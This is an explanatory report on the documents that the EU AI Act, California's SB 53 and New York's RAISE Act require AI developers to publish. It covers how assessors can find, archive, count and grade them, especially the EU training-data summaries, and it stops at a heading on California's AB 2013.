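# Public documents required by AI transparency laws as evidence for AI assessments

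## What the laws make public and who uses it

AI transparency laws require developers of advanced AI models to publish information about those models. The European Union's AI Act requires a summary of the data used to train each model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report each time a developer releases a new model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) will require the same two documents from January 2027. A mandated public document is one that a law requires a developer to publish. Developers also file confidential documents with regulators and publish a good deal voluntarily.

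The companies that build the most advanced AI models hold most of the evidence about them. A developer knows what data went into training, which dangerous abilities it tested for, and how early versions of the model behaved. Outsiders can query and test the finished model and read what the company publishes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, with too little information about how companies acquire data, how they handle safety and security, what they test before release, and what their models do in the world afterwards.

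That shortage is a practical problem for assessors, the people who judge AI capabilities and risks, when they have to rely on public evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews the science on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI for governments. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to summarise the research every year. The assessors in both groups get much of their evidence from the companies they assess, but they cannot compel a company to hand over a test result.

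### The documents, their dates and their confidential side

| Document | Who must publish it | Since when | What stays confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary (EU AI Act) | Every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source models | 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before that date | Technical documentation, including test results; the exact mix of data sources |
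| Frontier AI framework (SB 53) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Redacted passages; summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
| Release report (SB 53) | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | 1 January 2026 | Redacted passages; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Framework and release report (RAISE Act) | The same two groups, if they offer their models in New York | 1 January 2027 | Redacted passages; internal-use summaries and incident reports |
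| Entry in the EU database of high-risk AI systems | Providers of systems for listed sensitive uses, and public bodies that use them | Tied to duties that start on 2 December 2027 | Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control |

The European summary has the widest reach of these documents. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish one, whatever the provider's size. Such a model can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. For the first year, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not enforce the duty. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

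For someone assessing risk, though, the public information is less useful than the information that stays private. Article 53 of the Act, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces it with the July 2026 amendments, also requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Providers give this documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. Providers also give some information to companies that build on the model. The only document about the model that the Act requires them to publish covers what it was trained on, so they don't have to tell the public what the model can do or how dangerous it might be.

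California's law covers fewer companies and deals directly with danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the law's definitions in full. A frontier model is a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual calculations). Whoever trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. The revenue threshold greatly affects what the public sees. A start-up with revenue of 100 million dollars that trained a frontier model would have to publish a release report with seven basic items, such as the release date and the supported languages, but not a framework or an account of catastrophic risk.

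The computing-power threshold excludes some worrying models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, reported that outside analysts then put only a few models above it, though they expected other major laboratories to cross it soon. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below it, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. A release report need not state how much computing power the training took, so an assessor who finds no report for a model cannot tell from the mandated documents whether the developer broke the law or was never covered by it. Legislators seem to have anticipated this problem. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify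 who is covered.

SB 53 keeps some information from the public through redactions and confidential filings. A developer may redact parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must then describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. An assessor can usually see that something was redacted, but confidential filings are harder to detect. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large frontier developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Developers also report critical safety incidents to the office. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law.

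According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosures and replaced them with confidential summaries. A developer must publish a release report only when it makes a model available to others. If a developer uses a model heavily in-house but never releases it, there may be no public information about it beyond the general passage on internal use that every framework must contain.

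New York's RAISE Act adds little new public material. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states mandate identical frameworks and release reports, so one document should serve both laws. The RAISE Act's confidential filings will go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In the EU, the duty to register systems in the public database may not have been postponed along with the other duties on stand-alone high-risk systems. The amendments of July 2026 moved those duties to 2 December 2027, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new schedule as covering sections 1 to 3 of the relevant chapter, and the duty to register is in section 5. Even so, the database seems unlikely to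 be well filled before that date, because the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk are among those postponed.

### Whether the European Code of Practice requires publication

The AI Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, roughly the most powerful ones. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Most of the large Western developers meet these duties by following a code of practice drafted by independent experts. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls the code a voluntary tool and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed.

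Signatories write a safety framework and, for each model, a model report. Published summaries of both would make up for much of what the Act keeps confidential, but Measure 10.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires them only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove whatever would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't need to summarise a model report if the model counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or the framework if all of their models qualify. Detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards go to the AI Office on request.

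A signatory that publishes nothing may therefore be in full compliance, and an assessor should not record this as a breach. The company also makes the first judgement of what is "necessary". SB 53, by contrast, requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework whether or not publication is necessary. The weakness of the European measure thus matters most for signatories below the California thresholds, because no law yet requires them to publish an account of risk.

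### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have created new liability for harm from AI and required developers to build in a way to shut their models down. Newsom then turned to a group of academics and policy experts, whose final report appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues based the report on the phrase "trust but verify". They argued that companies hold much of the expertise, so policy should draw on it, first by requiring companies to publish information and then by giving others the means to check it. They supported this with cases from consumer products and the energy industry, and recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules intended partly to help policymakers learn what later rules should contain. The legislature copied one of the report's eight principles, on building a "robust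 and transparent evidence environment", word for word into the act's opening findings.

The fullest account of the reasoning behind SB 53 came a year after the law passed, in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report starts from an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma. Companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims, and the accumulated evidence informs the next round of policy. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead that report, co-wrote *Trust but Verify*. The Carnegie report is a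 good guide to the law's purpose but weaker evidence that the law works, since some of its authors helped devise the approach.

It is unclear how much verification the law provides for. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and it protects certain employees who report dangers. Singer and Phillips-Robins put the maximum penalty at one million dollars per violation and note that legislators removed a requirement for outside audits before the final vote. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules up to June 2026, finds a broad consensus that developers should publish safety frameworks but no clear agreement on outside evaluation, which is optional in California and New York and compulsory in Illinois. Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California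 will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, the provisions for verification are less developed than those for trust, and some of the checking is left to people who use the documents.

### Judging a document as evidence

Three tests help show why a published document may still be of little use. A document is *informative* if reading it should change what an assessor believes. News that a model gave expert-level help in a weapons test is informative, while a list of supported languages is not. A document is *comparable* if an assessor can compare its entries with another developer's. Two training-data summaries with the same size band ticked pass this test because the Commission set the same bands for everyone. A document is *complete* if no required document or field is missing. A large frontier developer's release report fails this test if it omits outside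 evaluators, since SB 53 requires a statement of how far they took part.

A document can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, the European template offers three size bands for text data: less than 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. A provider that ticks the middle box has given a complete and comparable answer, yet its training data could be ten thousand times larger than that of another provider in the same box. The Commission kept the bands very broad to protect trade secrets. Frameworks tend to have the opposite problem. SB 53 does not prescribe the standards or methods that a framework should use, so a company may describe its own danger thresholds in revealing detail but in terms that an assessor cannot compare with a competitor's.

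The type of statement also matters to an assessor. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, that promise is a plan. It shows what the company intends and carries some legal weight, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it contains no information about any particular model. If the release report for a new model then gives a score below the company's danger threshold, the assessor has a self-reported result. The company chose the test, ran it, decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, and wrote the summary.

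A result counts as checked only if someone other than the developer had enough access to reach a conclusion the developer does not control. The European code usefully defines an "independent external" evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. Under the code, signatories should also bring in such evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists exceptions for models already proven comparably safe and for companies that made reasonable efforts but could not secure an evaluator. On outside testing, SB 53 only requires developers to disclose how far third parties were involved, and they can lawfully answer "not at all." If a developer states in a release report that an outside firm tested the model and found no serious danger, this is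 still a self-reported result until the firm publishes its own findings or someone else repeats the test.

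## Collecting the documents and counting what is missing

An assessor has to gather the mandated documents one at a time, mostly from developers' websites. The assessor first lists the models that require a document, then searches the developer's site and the pages that distribute each model, saves a dated copy of each document, records which models it covers, and logs any that are missing. Most published accounts of this work concern the EU's training-data summaries, which a few outside researchers have tried to collect in full. The same steps work for California's release reports. For frontier AI frameworks, the assessor lists companies instead of models, because each framework belongs to a company.

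### Listing the models

An assessor has to list the required documents before searching for them, because the documents found don't show which others were never published. Suppose an assessor has found 12 summaries. The record is complete if the law required summaries for 12 models, but most of it is missing if the law required them for 40. An assessor who builds the list from the search results will also tend to leave out developers that publish nothing.

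For the EU summaries, each entry on the list needs the provider, the exact version name, the date the model went on the EU market and the name of any model it derives from. Summaries for models marketed before 2 August 2025 are not due until August 2027, so the date shows whether an unpublished summary counts as missing yet. The name of the original model helps explain what a summary covers because, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its provider has to summarise only the data it used for the modification.

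The summary template has a field for the date a model was placed on the market, so that date can be hard to establish when the summary is missing. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the German technology site heise, that in September 2026 the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. An assessor has to work from release announcements, the provider's current list of models and the dates on public repositories. In California, coverage also depends on computing power, which a release report need not state, so some models will have to stay on the list as "possibly covered".

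### Searching for the documents

The Commission expects providers to post the summary on their official websites in a "clearly visible and accessible manner" and beside the model wherever the public can obtain it, but providers have followed this loosely.

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for published summaries in January 2026. They queried search engines for the template's title and the article number, tried AI search tools, and then manually checked each model's repositories, the providers' legal pages and the technical reports. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found no summaries from any of them. This matched Open Future's complaint in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had gone on the EU market without a meaningful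 summary.

They then used a public catalogue of open-source models to find four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also counted a fifth document, a file in the repository of Microsoft's Phi-4. Its structure resembled the template, but nothing in it identified it as the summary the AI Act requires. They assessed it anyway, reasonably assuming that anyone looking for the summary would take this file to be it.

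More summaries had appeared by the time enforcement began, but they were still hard to find. The AI Accountability Lab, a group at Trinity College Dublin where two of the three authors work, keeps the fullest inventory. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), OpenAI had put its summaries on a generic help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Some providers' summaries were several links deep. Google, Anthropic and Mistral had dedicated pages, but the researchers found them more or less by accident. A few providers had a clearly marked section for legal documents.

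The format varies as well. In *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, Maynard collected summaries for 11 models from seven providers and found the same template published in five ways. Google used a PDF in the style of a transparency report, Meta and OpenAI used PDF forms, Microsoft used a plain text file, and the Swiss AI Initiative put a PDF in the model's repository. Hugging Face built an interactive page, and Maynard had to extract the completed template from the application's source code.

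An assessor should also search for looser titles, such as the common "data summary", and check help centres and compliance pages as well as model pages.

### Saving copies and logging the gaps

Blankvoort and colleagues saved a PDF of each summary before they scored it, in case the provider changed the original. Changes are likely. If a provider trains a model further on data that alters the summary, the European Commission expects it to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The saved copy should include the date, the original's web address and the address of the page that linked to it. Storing a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, helps others confirm later that the copy is unaltered. Interactive pages may need screenshots too.

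The next step is to record which models the document covers. A provider may use one summary for several models only if the content would be identical for all of them, and it must name each model. The lab found that many summaries named a single model and did not mention its derivatives. Google published single documents for broad groups such as the "Gemma/Gemini Pro family", even where it had trained the models in significantly different ways. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often showed important differences. Those differences are a good reason not to assume that a summary covers a model it doesn't name.

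For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the lab found a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol. It suggested that OpenAI might not need a separate summary for Sol if Sol were built on Luna, though it leaned towards treating the two as separate models. The Commission's guidance seems to support this view, because it requires each version to have a summary of at least the additional data where the training data differ. Outsiders do not know whether the data differ, so they cannot tell whether a summary for Sol is missing or was never required.

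A log with only "found" and "missing" would leave out most of this. The table shows how an assessor might record five entries from *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running inventory, as it stood on 2 December 2026.

| Model | Summary found? | What to write in the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Yes | Covers Luna by name |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | No | Not found; unclear whether OpenAI owes a separate one |
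| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family (Nvidia) | Yes | One document for several models; list each model it names |
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | Yes | Published early; not due until August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | No | Not found; already due, because the model came out in November 2025 |

Each "not found" should be recorded with the date, the pages searched and the search terms, because a failed search is weak evidence that a document does not exist. In mid-2026, before enforcement began, Maynard reported that Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not published summaries using the template. By 7 August the lab had found summaries from all three. The companies may have published in between, or Maynard may have missed pages that the lab later came across. Without a detailed search log, nobody can tell which.

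Maynard attributed most of the absences to the 2027 extension, but the extension cannot explain the one he lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. Checking each absence against the model's release date catches this kind of mistake.

### How complete the EU collection is

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one | Found as a share of the total |
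|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | No count | – |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| 2 December | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries rose sixteenfold in under eleven months, and much of the increase came around the start of enforcement on 2 August. The share of models with a summary did not rise between August and December, because the list of missing models grew faster than the collection. This doesn't show that compliance got worse, because the lab must have added older models that its August count left out. More than 20 of the 46 models on the December list had come out before 7 August.

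The December share is 80 / (80 + 46), or about 63%. This rough figure is too low as an estimate of the share of models covered, because the 80 are documents, some of which cover several models, while the 46 are models. For Anthropic, the lab had found nine documents and listed six models without one, which gives 9 / 15, or 60%. But two of the nine documents cover two named models each, so the nine cover 11 models, and the share of models covered is 11 / 17, or 65%. The effect could be larger for other developers, since the Swiss AI Initiative's first summary covers four models. If the 80 documents covered two models each on average, the share of models covered would be 160 / 206, or 78%.

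Two other problems make it too low. First, the lab calls its missing list preliminary, and some models on it may not need a summary of their own. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 entries, and because it publishes summaries for whole model families, whether some of those 14 belong on the list may depend on how one reads "family". Second, the lab will have failed to find some summaries that exist.

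Other problems make the figure too high. The 80 include summaries that are not due yet for four Microsoft models released in 2023 and 2024 (Phi-1, Phi-1.5, Phi-2 and Phi-3). Without them, the share is 76 / 122, or 62%. More seriously, the missing list can contain only models the lab knows about. It has no Chinese models, although in August the lab named several Chinese companies that had released models without publishing a summary. If another 30 models needed summaries and nobody had found any, the share would fall to 80 / 156, or 51%.

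The 63% figure has errors in both directions, and the largest can't be sized, so an assessor should not quote it as a compliance rate. Reporting the two counts, with their date and who made them, is safer. For a particular assessment, it is better to choose a short list of models in advance and check each one. Anthropic's six missing summaries, for example, are all for older versions, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, while every newer Claude model in the inventory has a summary. The set is therefore nearly complete for someone assessing Anthropic's current models, but not for someone studying how its training data has changed since August 2025.

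The total is also a poor guide to which models have summaries. Microsoft alone supplied 20 of the 80, many of them for small or old models. The total doesn't measure how much the documents contain, either. The lab gave a C or C+ for transparency to most of the ones it had graded.

### Central lists, restricted pages and withdrawn versions

No official body appears to keep a central collection of the EU summaries. Maynard writes that "there is no registry". Blankvoort and colleagues recommended that the AI Office set up a portal to host every summary, with an online form for filling them in. The Commission has said it aims to offer the template as an online form, but this alone would not put the completed summaries in one place.

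The AI Act does provide for a different official list. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. This list would help with the first step for the most powerful models, but it would leave out all the others and not contain the summaries.

The AI Office may know more than outsiders do. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, but providers' replies do not automatically become public.

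California's SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and release reports on their own websites. It is unclear whether any state office keeps a list of these documents. An assessor should plan to collect them directly from the developers, and could ask the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential filings, whether it has such a list.

The closest thing to a European repository is an unofficial list, the AI Accountability Lab's *Discovered Public Summaries*. On 21 August 2026 it listed 44 summaries, each with links to the page where the researchers found it and to an archived copy. It is the sensible place to start an EU collection, but it depends on one university group's searches, so an assessor should still check providers' own sites for newer versions and for models the lab has not listed.

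Archived copies matter most when the original becomes hard to reach. If a developer puts a document behind a login, later readers may not be able to check quotations from it, and public web archives usually cannot save the page. A summary available only to registered customers would hardly meet the Commission's expectation of public access. The assessor should log such a document as found but restricted, with the date and the type of account used.

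When a developer replaces a document at the same web address, a reader who follows an old citation sees the new text and may conclude that the assessor misquoted it. If the developer removes the document, the reader may think it never existed. The EU template has a field for links to earlier versions, and *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) gives credit in its scoring scheme for using the field and for marking outdated versions. Where a developer leaves the field blank, the assessor's dated copy may be the only evidence of what the earlier version contained. If a document has been removed, the assessor should log when they last saw it and when it was gone, so that nobody later counts it among the summaries that a provider never published.

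## Reading the EU summaries of training data

The European Commission wants each summary to cover every stage of training, from pre-training on huge amounts of text to the later adjustments that shape a model's behavior. It doesn't require providers to cover material that a model only retrieves while answering a question. An assessor can learn from a well-completed summary which languages and abilities to test, which test questions may have been in the training data, and which other models were used to train the model. Most of the largest developers have published much less than that.

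### What each part of the template covers

| Part | What the provider must state | What an assessor could learn from a full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model identification | Exact versions, any model it was built from, date on the EU market | Which models the answers describe, and whose summary to read next |
| Type and size of content | A size band each for text, images, audio and video; kinds of content; languages; latest collection date | Which abilities and languages to test, and which tests the model may have seen |
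| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest | The training material itself, which anyone can download and search |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of content | Only that the material exists |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already public; otherwise a general description | Roughly what outsiders cannot inspect |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, list of the largest domains | Whether the developer collected from particular sites |
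| User data | Whether chats or other services supplied data, and which services | Whether what users write feeds back into the model |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data | Whether the model learned from a competitor's model or an unreleased one |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books or human-labelled data | Material that appears nowhere online |
| Opt-outs | How the provider respects requests not to use content | Which parts of the web may be missing |
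| Illegal content | A general description of how the provider avoids or removes it | Whether the provider filters out child abuse and terrorist material |

For model testers, the latest collection date is probably the most useful line in the general part. If the questions in a test were online before that date, the model may have trained on them, and a high score may partly reflect memory. Like the bands for text, the other size bands are too broad to help much: the middle one for images runs from 1 million to 1 billion. Providers also measure size after cleaning and filtering, so the band doesn't show how much they collected. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the group's categories of data source but criticises it for replacing precise figures on size and composition with broad ranges.

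Providers have to name a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning that it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. At most 33 text datasets can pass that threshold for any one model. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. The developer could then cover a collection of 1 billion tokens on virology in a general description of the smaller datasets, even though that collection might matter a great deal to someone assessing biological risk.

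Providers must list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The rule covers only domains scraped by a provider's own crawlers or by crawlers working for it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that got most of its web text there could publish a complete domain list that omitted most of the websites in its training data. To find those websites, an assessor needs to know which version of Common Crawl the developer used.

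The list could also be very long. A provider that scraped 20 million domains would have to name 2 million of them, which it could do in a downloadable file. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty over the scope of the rule. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders (owners of copyright or similar rights) on request whether they used a site that is not on the list.

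Synthetic data is text or other content that an AI model generated. If the model that generated it is on the market, the provider must name that model. This covers distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The names could help an assessor compare test results, because two models trained on the same model's outputs may share its errors, which would make agreement between them weaker evidence.

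### Scores and grades

Blankvoort and colleagues turned the template into 242 checks, each of which assesses one piece of information for one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score, which is meant to show whether people can find the information, understand it and act on it.

An evaluator gives each check 1 point if the answer is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the points by a weight. Questions about specific data sources have higher weights than generic questions. The totals become percentages and then letter grades from A+ to F. The score excludes checks that don't apply, so a provider that used no synthetic data doesn't lose points for naming no models. Optional fields count the same as mandatory ones, because the researchers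 wanted to reward providers that volunteer more.

The paper describes the scores as averages of averages, but the published figures don't fit this. In AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the section on public datasets scores 35% for clarity, 18% for completeness and 100% for both consistency and correctness. These average 63%, but the published transparency score is 36%. The evaluators seem to pool all the checks by weight, so qualities with more checks, or more heavily weighted ones, count for more. Recalculating a grade therefore requires the individual checks.

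By 2 December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | 2 | B+ to A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | B+ to A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ |
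| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Small open projects scored highest. The 19 summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all scored C or C+ for transparency and C or D+ for usefulness, far below the open projects. The differences among the four companies are too small to rank them.

The word "correctness" could mislead an assessor. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% for correctness on public datasets, private datasets, user data and synthetic data, even though the lab found most of the required information on them missing. The evaluators could not confirm the answers because they had no access to Anthropic's training data. The score is better read as a sign that they found no errors in the little that Anthropic had written.

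A summary with short answers can also get a high grade. Bria AI states that it trained its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, about which the Commission asks very little. Most of the checks therefore did not apply, and the summary now has a B+ and an A+. The use of licensed data may reassure a rightsholder, but a risk assessor still learns little about the content of that data.

In the original study, one person scored each summary and a second person reviewed the scores with them. They recorded no disagreements, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than if two people had scored the summaries separately and agreed. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not yet tested the method with rightsholders, regulators or other intended users.

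### Two summaries side by side

Two summaries from July 2026 illustrate the lab's grades. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5 of the Apertus models, received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, received a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

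| Field | Apertus v1.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | 18 named datasets, most with links, licences and notes on filtering | Common Crawl, with no version, and unnamed specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Scraped data | "Yes", with no crawler name, dates or domains | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026; kinds of site and endings such as .com and .org, but no domains |
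| Removal of illegal content | A classifier that removes toxic text, with its underlying model and training data named | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" |

The answers on public datasets differ the most in practical value. The datasets the Swiss team names include FineWeb-2, a multilingual collection of web text derived from Common Crawl. An assessor can download it and search for test questions or passages on a dangerous subject. The Swiss team filtered the datasets further before training, so finding a passage there wouldn't prove that the model saw it, but failing to find one would be useful evidence that it didn't. An assessor can't do the same for Claude Opus 5, because Common Crawl issues new versions periodically and, without the version, an assessor doesn't know which pages to search.

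Anthropic's summary received the lower grade but has the better answer on scraped data. It names the company's crawler, describes how the crawler treats websites that restrict access, and gives dates. The Swiss team ticked "yes" for both crawlers and synthetic data, but the archived copy of its summary has no further answers on either. The evaluators had left out the follow-up questions on both subjects for the first Apertus summary, which suggests that the team answered "no" in that one. The team may have started crawling and generating data since, or it may have ticked the wrong boxes. An assessor who needs to know should write to the team.

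Detailed answers also let readers find weaknesses. The Swiss team excluded pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, including from web data going back to 2013. It used the same opt-out list for version 1.5, whose data runs to April 2026. A website that opted out in the summer of 2025 may therefore still have older pages in the training data. Anthropic writes that it respects opt-outs "where appropriate", which is less definite and so harder to check.

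Anthropic's summary contains facts that an assessor could use when planning tests, although none of them includes an amount. Some of the training data dates from July 2026, the month the model was released, so it could include almost any test that was public by then. Anthropic also used chats from users who allowed it, text from physical sources it had acquired, and synthetic data from its own unreleased models. The summary reports no audio or video data.

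The AI Accountability Lab found the same gaps across the 39 summaries it had located by 7 August 2026. Most providers named Common Crawl without giving a version, and none listed the domains they had scraped. Mistral did not name its crawler. In Grok's section on removing illegal content, xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material or any relevant measures. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter such content, so readers cannot tell whether it used them for the model in question.

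An assessor should record a "may use" answer as unknown, because the developer has neither said that it applied the safeguard nor said that it didn't.

### Trade secrets and the minimum standard

Developers argue that details of their training data are valuable secrets. xAI made the argument most directly in a lawsuit against California, which has its own law on training data. *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that the company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI later added that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). This is plausible, since a competitor could learn from a domain list which sites a leading developer thought worth scraping. Concern about secrecy also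 helps explain the grades, because the Swiss team already publishes its training data and so reveals no secrets by completing the form.

The other defence is that the requirements are modest. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", and under the AI Act's recitals, summaries should be "generally comprehensive" instead of technically detailed. A provider can fill in every mandatory field and still lose marks, because Blankvoort and colleagues count the optional ones too, so a grade of C does not prove that the provider broke the law.

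Neither argument works well for the mandatory fields. The Commission took trade secrets into account when it decided what to ask, which is why providers need only tick a box for licensed data and don't have to disclose the proportions in which they mixed their sources. It still kept the domain list. A provider that leaves the list out on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive is asking for an exception that the Commission considered and did not grant.

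The AI Office has been able to act on such omissions since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider, evaluate a model and restrict the model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It may also check whether a provider has completed the template correctly and request corrections. It will not check whether a developer used a particular book or website, so even a summary accepted by the office would not be independent confirmation of whether that work or site was used.

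Little is public about how the office has used these powers. Its first requests for information, in August, included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on the models. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the office is investigating whether providers' summaries comply. Until the office publishes a decision, an assessor can report that a field is empty or vague but should not call the summary unlawful, or treat the lack of a fine as approval.

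### Why a good grade may not help a risk assessor

The Commission designed the summaries mainly for people with legal rights to protect. Its explanatory notice first lists copyright holders and people whose personal data developers may have used, and only later lists research into the risks of training data. Blankvoort and colleagues based their checks on the same aims, so their grades mostly measure how well a summary serves rightsholders and the public.

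Those readers need different information than a risk assessor does. An illustrator who wants to keep her work out of future models needs the crawler's name so that she can block it. The name is almost useless to someone judging whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. That person would want to know whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more transmissible, but the Commission doesn't ask developers to report this. The section on illegal content covers material that is illegal under EU law, so it doesn't cover the majority of dangerous scientific papers, which are legal to publish.

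*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by the CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the California law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and that without transparency about data, outsiders cannot tell whether developers have removed it. Even the EU summaries at the top of the table do not solve this problem. The Swiss team describes a filter for toxic text but mentions none for weapons-related science. Its openness still helps, because an assessor can search the public datasets directly.

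An assessor should therefore consider the section relevant to their question, not just the overall grade. Claude Opus 5 scored 90% for transparency on data processing, which covers opt-outs and illegal content, but 36% on public datasets. The second figure matters far more to someone checking whether a test was in the model's training data. Even a summary graded D+ for usefulness may give the latest collection date, which can be enough for an assessor to decide that a test is too old to trust.

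### California's AB 2013

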